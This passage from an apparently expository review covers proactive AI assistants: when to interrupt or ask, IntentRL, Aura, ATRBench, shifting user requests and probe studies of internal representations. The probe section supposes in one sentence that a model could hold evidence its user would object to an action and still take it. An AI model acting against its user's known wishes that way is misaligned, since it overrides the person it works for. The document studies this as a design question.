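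The average also implicitly assumes how bad a needless interruption is compared with a missed chance to help. At these rates, in a 60-turn session lasting roughly half an hour, IntentFlow would interrupt needlessly about five times and fail to help about four times. Claude-Haiku-4.5 would interrupt needlessly about twice and fail to help 15 times. Claude-Haiku-4.5 is the better assistant if a needless interruption is more than about four times as bad as a missed chance to help, which seems quite possible for someone giving a presentation.

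### What would the user have done without help?

A model can also match the labels by correctly predicting that a user needs help, and then give help that makes things worse. Tang and colleagues cite work in which a model predicted failures well but lowered the overall success rate, because its interventions spoiled attempts that would have succeeded.

In a comparison of 13 tests and studies of language-model assistants, eleven measured no outcomes for people, and none followed individual users over time. ProMemAssist had 12 participants for about an hour each. Only SCALA studied everyday use, covering 1,508 students and 2,608 sessions over a semester. Its records were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't follow individual students, and it evaluated the help given rather than the choice to stay silent.

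Data from an assistant in use are also hard to interpret, because they record whether users accept or refuse help when the assistant interrupts, but not whether they would have wanted help when it stayed silent. An assistant that learns only from acceptances may therefore keep helping the people who accept readily and overlook others.

Designers can get around this by having the assistant make some decisions at random and recording the probabilities. Suppose the old assistant interrupted in a certain situation with probability 0.2, and a new one always would. To estimate how well the new assistant would do, the designers count each recorded interruption in that situation five times. If the old assistant never interrupted there, they have no interruptions to count. This simple form of the method also assumes that one interruption doesn't affect the next situation, which is rarely true with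 people.

### IntentRL: questions before a long task

An assistant that wrongly guesses what a user wants from a report can waste half an hour reading web pages. IntentRL uses a small model, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user before the research assistant starts. The hidden state is everything the user wants from the report, and it stays fixed. Each action is a question.

Luo and colleagues define the reward as the value of the information a question brings, but they calculate it from how similar the question is to an item on a list of what the user wants, not from how much each answer would improve the report. A single question scores higher than two bundled together, and repeated or irrelevant questions lose points. They produced 2,347 turns of dialogue from 50 research tasks and later added practice with a simulated user.

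The table shows how graders scored the finished reports on 50 other tasks from the same benchmark.

| Research assistant | No questions | Its own questions | IntentRL's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Deep Research | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 39.4 | not tested | 45.3 |
| Tavily Deep Research | 39.4 | not tested | 42.1 |

These gains probably overstate what a real user would notice. The researchers had removed details from the requests, so there was more to ask about. They also drew part of the simulated user's wishes from the grading rubrics, so a good question could reveal what the grader was looking for. On a test with real user profiles and unaltered requests, the personalisation score still rose from 5.3 to 6.1 with OpenAI Deep Research and from 5.7 to 6.2 with Qwen Deep Research. Qwen's own questions lowered its score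 to 4.6.

IntentRL always asks a fixed number of questions, nine in the main test. It therefore learns what to ask but never whether to ask. About 36% of its questions matched one of the user's wishes, and together they uncovered 27% of the wishes. (The paper defines these two figures the other way round, but the way they change with the number of questions fits only this reading.)

With three questions, 43% matched, or about 1.3 matches. Nine questions produced 3.3, so every three extra questions added about one more match. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the user minds answering, which the reward does not include. Twelve questions led to worse reports than nine, even with a simulated user who never tired of answering.

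### Aura: a belief at run time

Aura tracks the user's face through a webcam while a language model explains something. It models the user's hidden state as engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. After each observation it updates its belief about that state, and it can then change the rest of the explanation, for instance by having the language model give an example, use simpler words or summarise. To avoid constant switching, it waits for persistent evidence and leaves at least three seconds between changes.

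Schuchert and Holz estimated the transition and observation probabilities from 24,929 sessions made up by GPT-4o. Aura chooses actions with the QMDP shortcut. It has no action for asking the user a question, and simply adding one wouldn't help, because QMDP assigns no value to gathering information.

Twenty people used Aura and two ordinary assistants to learn distinctions between easily confused concepts.

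| Assistant | Time spent with the assistant | Correct answers afterwards | Self-rated learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aura, built on Llama-3-8B | 73 s | 89.3% | 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 s | 89.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 93 s | 90.4% | 0.54 |

People finished sooner and did about equally well, and 11 of the 20 liked Aura best. The difference in learning gain was significant only in the direct comparison with Llama-3-8B, not in a test across all three assistants.

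The study doesn't show that the belief was responsible. Aura's added styles include summaries and simpler language, which may save any reader time. Schuchert and Holz argue that removing any component would turn Aura back into the ordinary assistant, but they could have compared it with a version that switched between the same styles at random, or one that acted on the single most likely state. Boger and colleagues made the second comparison in simulated handwashing and found that using the belief worked modestly better.

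### Asking now for later use

All the questions so far served the current task. An assistant that works for someone over months can also ask about preferences it will need later. If it learns while planning a dinner that the user avoids loud or crowded events, it can decline a party invitation a month later when the user is offline.

Wu and colleagues built ATRBench to test this, using 20 invented users with 284 hidden preferences in total. Each assistant first handled everyday tasks for a simulated user, who revealed a preference only if the assistant asked about it. The assistant then made decisions alone, each of which depended on one preference. A program checked only the first relevant decision, since an absent user can't correct a mistake. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

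| Model | No advice | Told that it may ask | Told to ask in each session | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3% | 19.4% | 25.3% | 93.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |
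| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

The models could use a preference once they had it, but they rarely uncovered one. Most asked few questions even when told they could. When told to ask, seven of the eight did so about once per session, but at most about one question in ten revealed a hidden preference.

Whether the models should have asked more depends partly on how often each preference is reused. In the forced condition, Claude Opus 4.7 asked each user about 29 questions and got about 1.4 more of 14 decisions right, or roughly 20 questions for each additional correct decision. Many users would rather put up with the mistake. However, ATRBench uses each preference only once. If a preference mattered in 20 later decisions, the ratio would be about one question per improved decision, which would look much more reasonable.

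Wu and colleagues chose preferences that a sensible assistant wouldn't assume, and their test gave no credit for equally sensible questions about anything else. The score therefore depends partly on luck in guessing which preferences they had chosen.

### When the user changes the request

IntentRL, like the folder assistant of Fern and colleagues, assumes that the user's wishes stay fixed. In real conversations people add details, correct themselves and move on to something else. Tack and colleagues turned existing tests into seven-turn conversations with six such changes. Each conversation ended with the original problem, so they could check the answer in the usual way.

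| Test | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% | 96.5% → 79.5% |
| Database queries | 80% → 71% | 75% → 72% | 75% → 68% |
| Web search | 65% → 57% | 51% → 40% | 55% → 52% |
| Software repair | 86% → 80% | 86% → 84% | 86% → 72% |

GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 dropped to zero on software repair, at least partly because each turn was limited to 100 tool calls. GPT 5.1 reached that limit mostly by searching through files.

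Performance fell most when the user switched tasks. On the mathematics problems, GPT 5.5 still scored 96% when the user only added details and 97% when the user only corrected them, but 87.5% when the user switched tasks. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted, it answered correctly 96% of the time after two corrections and 82% after two switches.

The models sometimes lose track of the user's goal, and they also make mistakes when they have it right. On the database queries, switching tasks lowered GPT 5.5's score from 80% to 65%. Giving it a correct summary of the user's current request at every turn raised the score to 75%, which suggests that losing track of the request caused about two-thirds of the drop.

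An assistant that keeps an explicit belief about the user's goal can allow for such changes with a transition probability. If the user switches tasks in 5% of turns, an assistant that is certain of the goal now should be only 95% certain before the next message, and a surprising message can then shift its belief quickly. These conversations didn't test whether the models would ask when a change left them unsure.

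### Do models act on what they represent?

A model may contain the information it needs for a good decision and still decide badly. Luo and colleagues (not the group behind IntentRL) looked for such cases in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models had to navigate a small grid with hidden obstacles or shop on a simulated website.

The researchers trained a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity which available action was best. They then compared the probe's choice with the model's.

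| Model | Grid: probe right, model wrong | Grid: model right, probe wrong | Shop: probe right, model wrong | Shop: model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

When Qwen2.5-32B chose the worse of two products, the probe picked the better one about four times in five. A probe can combine information in a way that the model never does, so this doesn't prove that the model had computed which product was better and failed to use the result. Changing the model's activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices.

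A different adjustment worked better. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity normally differs between better and worse actions, and added that difference to the activity while the model was deciding. The success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. In the shop, the average reward for Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.36 to 0.45.

None of these tasks involved asking a user. If the same gap exists in tasks that do, a model could contain good evidence that its user would object to an action and still take it. Recognising uncertainty would then not be enough, because the model's choice between asking and acting would also have to depend on it.

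### Learned policies or explicit beliefs?

The best argument for learned policies is that nobody can list everything a user might want. The folder assistant had 226 possible goals, but the possible goals behind a request for a research report can't be listed that way. Aura's explicit belief was manageable because it covered only four states, which leave out what the user is trying to learn. A learned policy can also use signals that no designer thought to include, and it can be fast, since IntentFlow needed only about 1.3 to 1.5 seconds per turn.

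PASK's weakness is that its penalties are only implicit in the training data, so a user who finds it too talkative can't raise the penalty for interrupting. A prompt that discourages interruptions may help, but nobody knows what penalty it corresponds to, or whether it will have the same effect in a meeting as in a lesson.

When an assistant has an explicit belief, adapting it to a user who minds interruptions more means changing one number, the penalty for interrupting. In the two-step example, when the probability that the user is behind is 0.4, asking is worth −2.9 and waiting −3.5, so the assistant asks. If the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the value of asking falls to −3.9 and the assistant waits. Anyone can check the calculation to see why the decision changed. The probabilities it starts from can still be bad, and Aura's came from invented conversations.

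The two approaches can also be combined. A language model could read the emails and the draft and estimate the probability that the user is behind, and a short program could then use that estimate and the stated costs to choose what to do. This would ensure that the estimate affected the decision. The experiments with probes suggest that a model making the decision itself may not use its own estimate. Designers would have to check the estimates against what happened. When the model estimates 0.4, the user should turn out to be behind about 40% of the time.

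This would work best for recurring decisions, such as whether to move a meeting or hand over a task. For an open-ended request, the language model would also have to propose the possible goals and questions, and the calculation can't account for a goal the model never proposed. In either case, the permission ledger can stay outside the model, since checking whether the user has authorised an email doesn't require a belief about what the user wants.
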